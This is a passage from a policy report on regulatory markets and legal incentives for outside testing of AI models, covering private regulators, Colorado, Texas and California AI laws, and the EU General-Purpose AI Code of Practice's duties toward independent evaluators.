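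4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations. It may also build its own tools, such as software that scans a car maker's driving data for dangerous behavior.
5. The government checks the regulators' results, for instance by sampling a bank's transactions for money laundering, and can suspend or revoke a license.

Hadfield and Clark's example for advanced AI models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would set a deadline for every developer, including those that publish their models' weights, to have a contract with a red-teaming company licensed by a panel of experts. The panel would require "high confidence" that a model can withstand the best available attempts to extract help with dangerous toxins, and would define that standard as it reviewed applicants. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit testing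 groups to raise more money or become businesses to compete for this work.

Clark and Hadfield's proposal let developers choose their regulator, but developers "would not have the option of remaining unregulated". It allowed for a voluntary stage only as a transition. If legislators were slow to act, companies could form a consortium to license regulators and publicize the resulting certificates, with a plan to hand the system to a public agency later.

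Later American bills, such as California's SB 813, kept the idea of private regulators but let developers choose whether to use them. In a compulsory scheme, a strict regulator can lose clients only to other licensed regulators, but in a voluntary one, clients can also leave the system altogether. A private regulator in a voluntary scheme therefore can't demand more access than developers will give in return for the reward.

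### Whether competition raises or lowers standards

Clark and Hadfield favor competition among private regulators mainly because it would attract money and engineers to the work of regulating AI. In 2017, the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American computer science, spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, and engineers could leave AI companies to start such businesses. Competitors might expose a regulator that was cheating. The government could then concentrate on perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

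The license is meant to guarantee safety, so that regulators compete on cost and convenience instead. But a regulator may cut costs by checking less, because the companies it regulates choose it, pay it and can replace it. Gujarat's ordinary system also required companies to hire a licensed private auditor and let them choose which one, and auditors there invented readings.

Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously and give the American credit rating agencies as an example. These companies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and they originally sold their grades to investors. In the 1930s, regulators began using the grades in rules about what banks could buy. In the 1970s, the agencies started charging the borrowers they graded, for whom a good grade now meant access to regulated markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate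 ratings and did not directly oversee their work. Enron had a high rating right up to its bankruptcy in 2001, and in 2008 the agencies suddenly cut entire classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk.

Clark and Hadfield also cite research by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors damaged its reputation, the rating agency S&P recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This is fairly direct evidence that competition can lower standards, and it suggests that concern for its reputation may not keep a private regulator honest when its clients prefer leniency. The government also could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many financial rules depended on the ratings.

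Their other examples are less informative about competition. Before the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing manage the staff who did certification work on the agency's behalf. In one year, a government inspector responsible for nearly 400 such workers at manufacturers reviewed the work of only nine of them. This was self-regulation with little supervision. An independent private regulator might have done better, but only under supervision.

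A program for medical devices is more encouraging. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor in place of separate national ones, and officials observe some of the audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The reward is convenience, and the growth shows that companies will accept an outside check that replaces several others. Participation doesn't measure whether devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

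England and Wales created something close to a regulatory market for legal services in 2007, with a public board overseeing several approved regulators. The regulators competed little because each was tied to a profession with its own training, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to qualify again. New kinds of legal businesses won customers, but the regulators mostly continued as before.

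None of these cases shows competing regulators improving one another's work, so the case for that effect is theoretical, and so far the theory depends heavily on what the government does. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game theory model in which a private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see its decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely. In the model, good methods cost the regulator more than they earn from clients, so without government money it does a poor job and companies take risks.

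The table uses a simplified version of the model to illustrate the problem. Good detection methods cost the regulator 1 unit per company, while poor ones cost nothing but never catch anyone. Companies behave safely only if the regulator's methods are good. Each government payment is worth 2 units.

| Government payment | Regulator's profit with good detection | Regulator's profit with poor detection |
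|---|---|---|
| None | –1 | 0 |
| Flat payment per company | 1 | 2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | –1 | 0 |
| Payment withheld if the regulator missed unsafe behavior | 1 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good detection deters companies from unsafe behavior, leaving the regulator nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the last arrangement, "vigilant incentives", which rewards a regulator whose clients are safe and penalizes one that overlooks a danger. The government has to discover the failure, however, and the table covers the case where it always does. If it discovers only a share *q* of the failures, a regulator with poor methods earns 2 × (1 – *q*), and one with good methods earns more only when *q* is more than half. A government unable to test AI systems itself would probably miss more than half.

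Bova and colleagues also found that generous payments have a drawback when the real risk from AI is low, because the regulators then slow companies down for little benefit. Their model assumes that the state can force companies to use a regulator, so its results don't apply directly to voluntary certification.

Outcomes are easiest to check where failures are common. A government can count car accidents and compare the records of two private regulators within a year or so. It can't rank red-teaming companies by the number of biological attacks their clients' models enabled, because that number will, with luck, stay at zero whether the testing is good or bad. Hadfield and Clark therefore rely instead on a panel of experts who assess the testers' methods. For the gravest risks, the license would certify only that testing looks competent, and price competition could lower the quality of the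 testing without any visible change in outcomes. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers of a given kind of AI can hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

### Colorado's presumption and defense

The first American AI laws with legal defenses did not set up private regulators. They were closer to Ohio's cybersecurity law, which protects businesses that follow a recognized framework. Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from the risk of discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and medical care. It placed a similar duty on "deployers", the companies that use the systems.

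Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers two forms of protection. Under the first, if the state attorney general sued, the court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act's section on developers and any rules the attorney general had issued. That section mostly called for documents, and a developer could earn the presumption without outside testing. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's foreseeable and harmful uses, its training data and how they had evaluated it for bias. They also had to publish a summary and notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

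The affirmative defense covered violations that a company found and fixed itself. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance, describes it in an article on enforcement. The company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of one of the following:

- feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to send
- adversarial testing or red teaming, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines or uses those terms
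- an internal review process

The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with both NIST's AI risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent recognized framework, or a framework the attorney general had designated.

Companies did not need outside testers to qualify for the defense under the act. An internal review earned the same protection as a red-team exercise by independent experts. Red teaming did not have to involve outsiders either. Hadfield and Clark quote the definition in the 2023 executive order that directed NIST to work on the subject, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and a company's own staff can carry out such an effort. Only the feedback route depended on outsiders. The act gave companies a mild incentive to open a channel for complaints, but it did not oblige them to give the people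 complaining any special access.

The framework condition in Colorado's act added little outside scrutiny. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess impacts and keep records. Hadfield and Clark say it leaves all the technical detail to the company. A business can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, but the act required only compliance.

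The protection was also narrow. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the defense applied to the attorney general's cases and not to discrimination claims that applicants brought under other laws. In this report's terms, it was regulatory credit, although the statute used the language of civil lawsuits.

No company ever used it. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it until June after industry and Governor Jared Polis complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*. Proposed amendments listed by the Colorado General Assembly included removing the presumption. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored it, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)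 that the earlier act had been "pretty aggressive".

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general has said that enforcement will wait until the office finishes writing its rules. The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about individuals, and it requires notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and, in some circumstances, human review. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, reports that the new law removes both the presumption and the affirmative defenses. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that companies that follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 lose their safe harbor.

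The rewritten law replaces the defense with what National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls a conditional cure period, in which the attorney general must in some cases give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The change weakens the incentive to test. Under the 2024 act, a company had to find a problem through its own efforts to qualify for the defense. With a cure period, it can wait for the attorney general to find the problem and then fix it. Companies still have other reasons to look for problems, since they remain liable under existing discrimination law. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that many will keep using the frameworks to show that they took reasonable care, though that evidence would have no guaranteed weight in court.

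### Texas's broader defense

Texas's legal defense took effect on January 1, 2026, as part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*), which became law in 2025. The act bans a short list of deliberate misuses, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves or commit crimes. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act. Companies have 60 days after a notice to fix an alleged violation.

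A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing"
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework

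Texas requires less than Colorado did. The act does not define testing, refer to NIST's use of the term or set a minimum standard of thoroughness. A company that relies on testing doesn't need to follow a risk framework, because that requirement applies only to companies that rely on internal review. Read literally, the provision protects even a company that discovers a violation and doesn't cure it, though a court would be unlikely to sympathize with a company that did nothing after a notice. Feedback counts whether or not the company invited it, so an outside researcher's complaint could help a developer that had tried to keep researchers away.

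The act doesn't require outside testers, and in-house testing earns full protection. It also presumes, without conditions, that everyone used reasonable care, so the presumption gives developers no reason to be more open.

It is unclear how often the testing defense would apply, because most of the bans depend on intent and a company seldom needs red-teaming to learn its own intent. The defense might help if a manager learned that an employee had built something illegal, or if testing revealed a hidden purpose in a purchased system. A developer would usually not need a defense under this act when its model causes harm that nobody intended.

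The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes another kind of credit, a regulatory sandbox program for testing innovative systems. An approved company can test a system for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended, but must send the state quarterly reports on the system's performance, risks and user feedback. The reports give officials information they would otherwise lack, but the company still runs the tests and writes the reports itself.

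### California's attempt to require audits

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering developers of very large AI models, initially those that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would have required them to write a safety protocol, assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and, from January 2026, hire a third-party auditor every year.

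The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the bill's safety duties and whether its internal controls worked. It would have had access to unredacted materials, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and show the attorney general the full one on request. Colorado's and Texas's laws required far less access to documents. But the bill did not require the auditor to test the model. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as in Gujarat's system before it was reformed. The bill did require a state agency to write rules for audits, and it made it illegal for auditors to knowingly misrepresent their findings.

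A developer that passed its audit would have gained no defense or presumption. In a lawsuit by the attorney general, the court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how closely the developer had followed it, but neither factor would have been conclusive. A good audit report might have helped to prove those points, but developers would have hired auditors because the law required it.

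| | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas's HB 149 | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check required | No | No | Yes, a yearly audit |
| In-house testing or review enough for protection | Yes, with a recognized framework | Yes; a framework is needed only for internal review | No protection offered |
| Legal reward | Affirmative defense; presumption of reasonable care | Freedom from liability; presumption of reasonable care for everyone | None |
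| Fate | Replaced before it took effect | In force since January 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether he would have accepted compulsory audits in a different bill.

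## The EU Code of Practice: what signatories owe outside evaluators and what they gain, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024, applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet the act's duties, and companies that sign it earn regulatory credit. By contrast, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors without rewarding them for passing.

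Article 53 of the act requires developers to document their models and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by adversarial methods.

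The AI Act doesn't require outside testers. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that only the preamble mentions them, and it lets developers choose "internal or independent external testing". The firm commitment to outside testing is in the code, so only signatories have made it.

### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, picked independent experts to write the code, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Under the first draft, published on November 14, 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", carried out by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. After release, they would also enable independent testing, for instance by giving researchers access, resources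 and a promise not to retaliate.

The drafters left three questions open and put them to readers: when outside testing might be counterproductive, who would count as a suitable evaluator in such an immature industry, and when safe harbors for researchers would be the right tool. The Decoder doubted whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models. It added that testing firms would learn a great deal about a developer's technology and would have to keep it confidential.

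The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which followed a second draft in December, included a separate commitment on outside assessment. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, signatories would obtain an independent assessment of its risks, including tests of the model, unless it was "sufficiently safe". After release, they would help outsiders carry out more exploratory assessments. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) interpreted the draft as narrowing third-party evaluations, with a grace period until November 2025.

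The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology trade bodies still saw serious problems with the draft, including its "burdensome" external risk assessments. The objection had some legal force, since the draft made external assessment a commitment, while the act's preamble treats it as optional.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for pre-release assessment by third parties, which they described as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. Their main argument was that testers have great discretion over how they test an AI model, so a company that tests its own model can bias the result without breaking any rule. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of syringes, boilers and very large online platforms.

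Platforms are the better analogy for AI models than boilers, because boiler inspectors work with settled standards, while evaluators of AI models have no agreed limits to measure against. The EU required outside audits of platforms before a mature auditing industry existed.

Soder and Oueslati's economic argument concerned the small European companies that build products on large models. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a startup has to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers. If nobody independent has tested the model, the startup carries the legal and reputational risk. Mandatory assessments would move the cost to the few developers that can most easily afford it. Soder and Oueslati wanted the code to require outside assessment by default, exempting only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They also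 wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to help pay for a market in assessment.

The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about two months after the act's deadline. It includes the exemption after a failed search but not the accreditation scheme. It no longer has a separate commitment on outside assessors, whose content moved to a measure on monitoring and an appendix on model evaluations. In the third draft, outside assessors would have assessed a model's systemic risks, partly by testing it. In the final version they only have to test it, and the company alone decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. The drafts don't show whether industry pressure caused the change. The drafters may also have doubted that enough organizations could review a company's entire risk management.

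### Outside testing before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires in Appendix 3.5 that qualified independent external evaluators test a model in addition to the company's own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company that lets an outside laboratory test for help with bioweapons still has to find someone to test for cyberattacks. The list of systemic risks always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

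A signatory must finish this testing before it puts the model on the market, and must repeat the affected parts when the model changes materially. During development, it can use lighter checks that don't involve outsiders. Under the Code, a company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

An evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models. It must secure its systems against intruders and agree to keep commercial secrets. Appendix 3.4 lists signs of expertise for testing teams, such as a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used test, or three years of work in the field.

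The evaluator must also be independent, which the chapter defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and reaching its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The chapter sets no threshold at which fees become financial dependence. An evaluator that earns nearly all its income from one developer would seem to fail this requirement. One paid by four developers would probably meet it, though it would still have a reason to keep all four happy, as Gujarat's auditors did. The signatory picks the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office.

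Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources, and Appendix 3.4 describes each of them:

- Access to the model includes, "as appropriate", its internal activations, its gradients (which show how a change to the model would alter its output), raw output scores, the chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- Information includes the model's specifications and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, again as appropriate.
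- On time, the text offers 20 business days as a minimum that would suit most risks and methods.
- Other resources include enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company can't withhold something merely because it would be inconvenient to provide, but it can argue that a given test doesn't need it. The company must also take into account the security risk of deeper access, and evaluator staff who might see unreleased model weights may have to pass background checks. The appendix mentions features of every level on Charnock and colleagues' scale of access but doesn't guarantee the deeper ones. The 20 days are also an example, and a company that allowed ten would have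 to explain why ten were enough.

Under the chapter, a signatory may not store or analyze evaluators' inputs to the model or its responses without their express permission. Otherwise a signatory could train its next model to do well on the same questions.

The AI Office learns much more about these tests than the public does. Before release, each signatory must send it a Model Report describing the access and resources that evaluators received and how their findings influenced the decision to release. Rather than describe the access itself, a signatory can have the evaluators do so directly to the AI Office. These descriptions let the regulator distinguish a week of ordinary prompting from a month of testing a model with reduced safeguards. The report must also include any available evaluator reports, subject to existing confidentiality agreements and the evaluators' control over publication.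 The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The code doesn't expressly forbid OpenAI and xAI from reviewing evaluators' findings before publication, as both do. Its passage on evaluators' control over publication covers what goes into the Model Report, so a company could argue that the passage doesn't apply to its contracts with evaluators. A veto over publication would still be hard to reconcile with that passage.

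### Free access after release

Once a model is on sale, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if it has one, and the matching version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories can provide this access through an online interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They can also meet the requirement by publishing the model's weights.

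Under the code, companies must publish their criteria for assessing applications. The criteria may be stricter for the version without safeguards than for the public one, which makes sense because that version will answer any question about pathogens. Each company writes its own criteria, decides who meets them and judges how many evaluators are enough. Longpre and colleagues had wanted an independent reviewer of applications and a way to appeal, but the code provides neither.

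The measure also contains a researcher safe harbor. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators:

1. don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission
2. don't deliberately use confidential user data in violation of EU law, and delete any they come across
3. don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety
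4. don't use findings to threaten the company or anyone else
5. follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure may not delay publication beyond 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The 2024 safe harbor proposal had allowed 90 days. "Technical" retaliation presumably means measures such as closing accounts, which was the complaint that started the safe harbor campaign.

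The promise appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted. A graduate student who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account, without applying, is still subject to the terms of service. An admitted evaluator may also have trouble enforcing the promise in court, because the signatory makes it in a code that the AI Office oversees and not in a contract with the evaluator. It would therefore be prudent for evaluators to ask for the same words in the access agreement.

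| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified independent evaluators whom the company chooses | Independent evaluators who meet the company's published criteria |
| Version without safety measures | As appropriate | Yes, the one with the fewest measures |
| Chain of thought | As appropriate | Yes, if the model has one |
| Activations, gradients, output scores | As appropriate | Not mentioned |
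| Company documents | As appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Time | 20 business days or more for most risks | Not specified |
| Cost to the evaluator | Not specified | None |
| Protection for the evaluator | Company may not analyze test data without permission | No retaliation; no training on test data without permission; limited delay of publication |

Commercial evaluators and government institutes will care most about the first column, and university researchers about the second. If companies apply Measure 3.5 in good faith, it will give researchers much more than they had in 2025. Neither Anthropic's free credits nor the tasks that OpenAI assigned to outside testers would have met the measure.

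### When a signatory can skip the outsiders

Both duties lapse for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model can be exempt for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment and have its Model Report on file with the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which is presumed for its own models, and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

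The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the company must know of no other difference, such as in the model's design or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

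Such a rule is sensible for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, and it spares scarce evaluators from repeating tests. A new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor, so an honest company could rarely use the exemption for the releases that matter most. The rule has two weaknesses: a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, and an exempt model can apparently become the reference for the next one. Suppose a company treats a two-point gain on a 100-point biology test as minor. If its models score 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58, each passes by comparison with the one before, but the last scores eight points higher than the first. The chapter requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but not a comparison with the oldest model in the chain.

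The exemption saves a company the cost of an evaluator. If the company can claim it for every risk, it also no longer has to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The company first decides for itself whether it qualifies and has to justify that decision in the Model Report, where the AI Office can question it. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the requirements it had skipped.

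The other exemption applies when a signatory searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This matches the proposal by Soder and Oueslati, who thought it would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market.

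The company writes the call for evaluators, and its terms affect who answers. A reputable evaluator may decline a contract that offers five days, a low fee and a ban on publishing. The chapter requires a signatory to justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office but sets no minimum terms for the offer. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the call and the replies. A company that finds no evaluator before launch is exempt from external evaluation at that stage, but it must still give outsiders free access to the model after release.

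### What signing earns

The chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act, but signatories gain an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for signatories to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission expects this to lower their administrative burden and give them more legal certainty. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

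The European Commission (2025) said in its questions and answers that supervision of signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other adequate means and explain why those means are enough, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

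A developer that opens its models to private evaluators can therefore expect fewer evaluations by the regulator. The American environmental and workplace-safety programs offered a similar bargain. The EU arrangement benefits the public only if the private evaluators are at least as thorough as the AI Office would have been.

The Commission also said that if a signatory doesn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office won't necessarily treat that as a breach. The office will assume good faith and help the company catch up.

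Signatories may also get credit when the Commission sets fines. Under Article 101 of the act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must take into account commitments the company has made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify a discount, and the Commission might use the same provision against a company that signed and then broke its commitments.

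A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of a €100 million fine, and that signing would cut the fine by a fifth. The credit is then worth €0.4 million a year (0.02 × €100 million × 0.2), well below the $3 million that deep access cost in the earlier example. The lighter fine alone would not persuade a reluctant company. Predictable supervision may be worth much more, because a dispute with the regulator can delay a product launch.

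Signing also requires more of some companies than others. A developer that already works with outside evaluators can sign and change little, while one that tests everything itself would have to find evaluators for several risks and build a version of its model for them to use. The code therefore probably attracts companies roughly in proportion to how open they already are, as the American disclosure programs did. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 and may have to explain to the AI Office why its in-house tests are as good as outside ones.

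### Why the credit is weaker than a presumption of conformity

Some commentators have overstated the code's legal force. A Mondaq article on the first draft described companies that follow the code as "presumptively compliant", with a safe harbor against claims that they had violated the act. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch wrote that compliance with the code creates a presumption of conformity, citing a passage in the preamble that says only that developers should be able to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance.

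In EU product law, following a harmonized standard gives a product a presumption of conformity. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these standards as operational rules that European standardization bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53 and 55, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard appears. Once they follow that standard, they are presumed to comply to the extent that it covers the duty in question.

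A company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply, and the Commission has to show otherwise. A signatory to the code gets no such presumption and has to make the case itself, using the code as its argument. Suppose a signatory gives evaluators 20 days with a model that still refuses dangerous questions, and the Commission believes that the refusals hid a serious capability. The Commission can decide that the tests did not satisfy Article 55, and the company can't defend itself by saying that it met the code's example of 20 days. If a harmonized standard specified exactly this test, the Commission would first have to rebut the presumption.

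The difference may seldom matter for a signatory that follows the code faithfully, because the Commission has already accepted the code as adequate and would look inconsistent if it punished compliance. It matters more in borderline cases, which are common because many of the code's duties depend on the word "appropriate".

Replacing the code with standards could weaken outside testing. Its drafters described the third draft as a bridge to a harmonized standard, and datenrecht.ch expected standards from August 2027 at the earliest. Hadfield and Clark's complaint about industry's influence on standards would apply here too. If a future standard covered risk assessment without requiring independent evaluators, a developer could follow it, gain the stronger presumption and stop inviting outside testers.

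### Claims by people whom a model has harmed

The code does not protect signatories from private lawsuits. It covers what a company must show the AI Office, and nothing in its safety chapter limits what an injured person can claim. The closest the chapter comes to such a limit is a recital in which signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court can still consider the facts in the report.

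The main EU-wide route to compensation will be the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, without proof of carelessness, if a defect in its product causes death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim compensation. Makers of components can also be liable, which may include the developer of a model used in another company's product.

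Since carelessness isn't the issue, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it tested a model thoroughly and followed the code. The directive allows a defense where a defect results from compliance with legal requirements, but the code is voluntary, so it would rarely help. In a few respects the code could still influence a case:

- Courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Breaking the code doesn't trigger this presumption by itself. A breach of Article 55 might, if courts decide that the article is a safety requirement of that type, and they haven't yet had occasion to do so.
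- In countries that keep the defense, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A clean report from strong evaluators would be some support. A report that describes the defect would destroy the defense.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the disclosure of relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. An evaluator's report is an obvious thing to ask for.

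In the earlier arithmetic, the code leaves F, the expected cost of damaging findings that later reach a court, unchanged or slightly higher. A signatory produces more outside reports than it otherwise would, and the code doesn't protect it from their use in civil cases. This benefits victims, because the state hasn't traded away their claims, but it gives a developer whose main fear is litigation little reason to sign. Negligence claims under national law differ slightly, because a company's adherence to the code can serve as evidence of reasonable care.

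### Who signed

The European Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted the duty to involve outside evaluators but must prove by other means that it complies with the documentation and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, according to an update on *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an unofficial page about the drafting. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

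The European Commission's list of signatories has shrunk from 28 names to 21. Eight names on the earlier version are missing from the newer one, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one company, AI Studio Delta, is new. The lists don't include reasons for the changes, but a signatory may withdraw at any time. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so the change has little bearing on the testing of frontier models.

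The total number of signatories is a poor guide to outside testing because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and most signatories are not among them. Among leading Western developers, only Meta refused to sign it. Even xAI, which rejected the rest of the code, evidently found the safety chapter acceptable enough to sign.

The signatories have also set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. It would be well placed to settle how many evaluators are "adequate" and what the published criteria should contain. Because its members are the companies being supervised, it may interpret both requirements leniently.

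### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office could advise developers, make requests of them and try to persuade them, and it could read the code's Model Reports. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

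Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from any developer of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine companies that break the rules, ignore its requests or refuse access.

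These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code. Meta, which didn't sign, can decline to make commitments to private evaluators, but it can't lawfully refuse an evaluator the Commission sends. If the Commission often used this power against companies outside the code, signing would become more attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar when it announced inspections of steel mills to encourage disclosure.

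By early October 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for two months. A fine in that time would have been exceptionally fast, because the Commission must first give a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It can also request documents without announcing it, so a lack of public action doesn't show that the AI Office has been idle. The AI Office also promised to assume good faith for a period with no fixed end, though a company that signed in the summer of 2025 can hardly still claim to need time to comply.

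### Did signatories give more access?

The best public comparison is still Future of Life Institute's, which is largely self-reported. Set beside the list of signatories, it looks like this:

| Developer | Position on the code | Outside testing before release, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: longest period three to five weeks |
| OpenAI | Signed | GPT-5: longest period two to three weeks |
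| Anthropic | Signed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: a week or less |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | More than five weeks, with unnamed evaluators |
| Meta | Refused | None listed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not on the list | None listed |

Every developer in the table that accepted the safety chapter reported outside testing, and the table lists none for those that did not. This is more likely because companies that already used outside evaluators found it easier to sign than because the code led them to use evaluators. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the final text existed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with outside evaluators on earlier models.

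Timing is also evidence against a large early effect. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after signing the code, and gave evaluators at most five business days, a quarter of the 20 that the code offers as an example. That doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are only an example, the AI Office had promised patience, and Anthropic may have regarded the model as similarly safe to an earlier one. But the longest period with named evaluators in the table was for the model released before the code.

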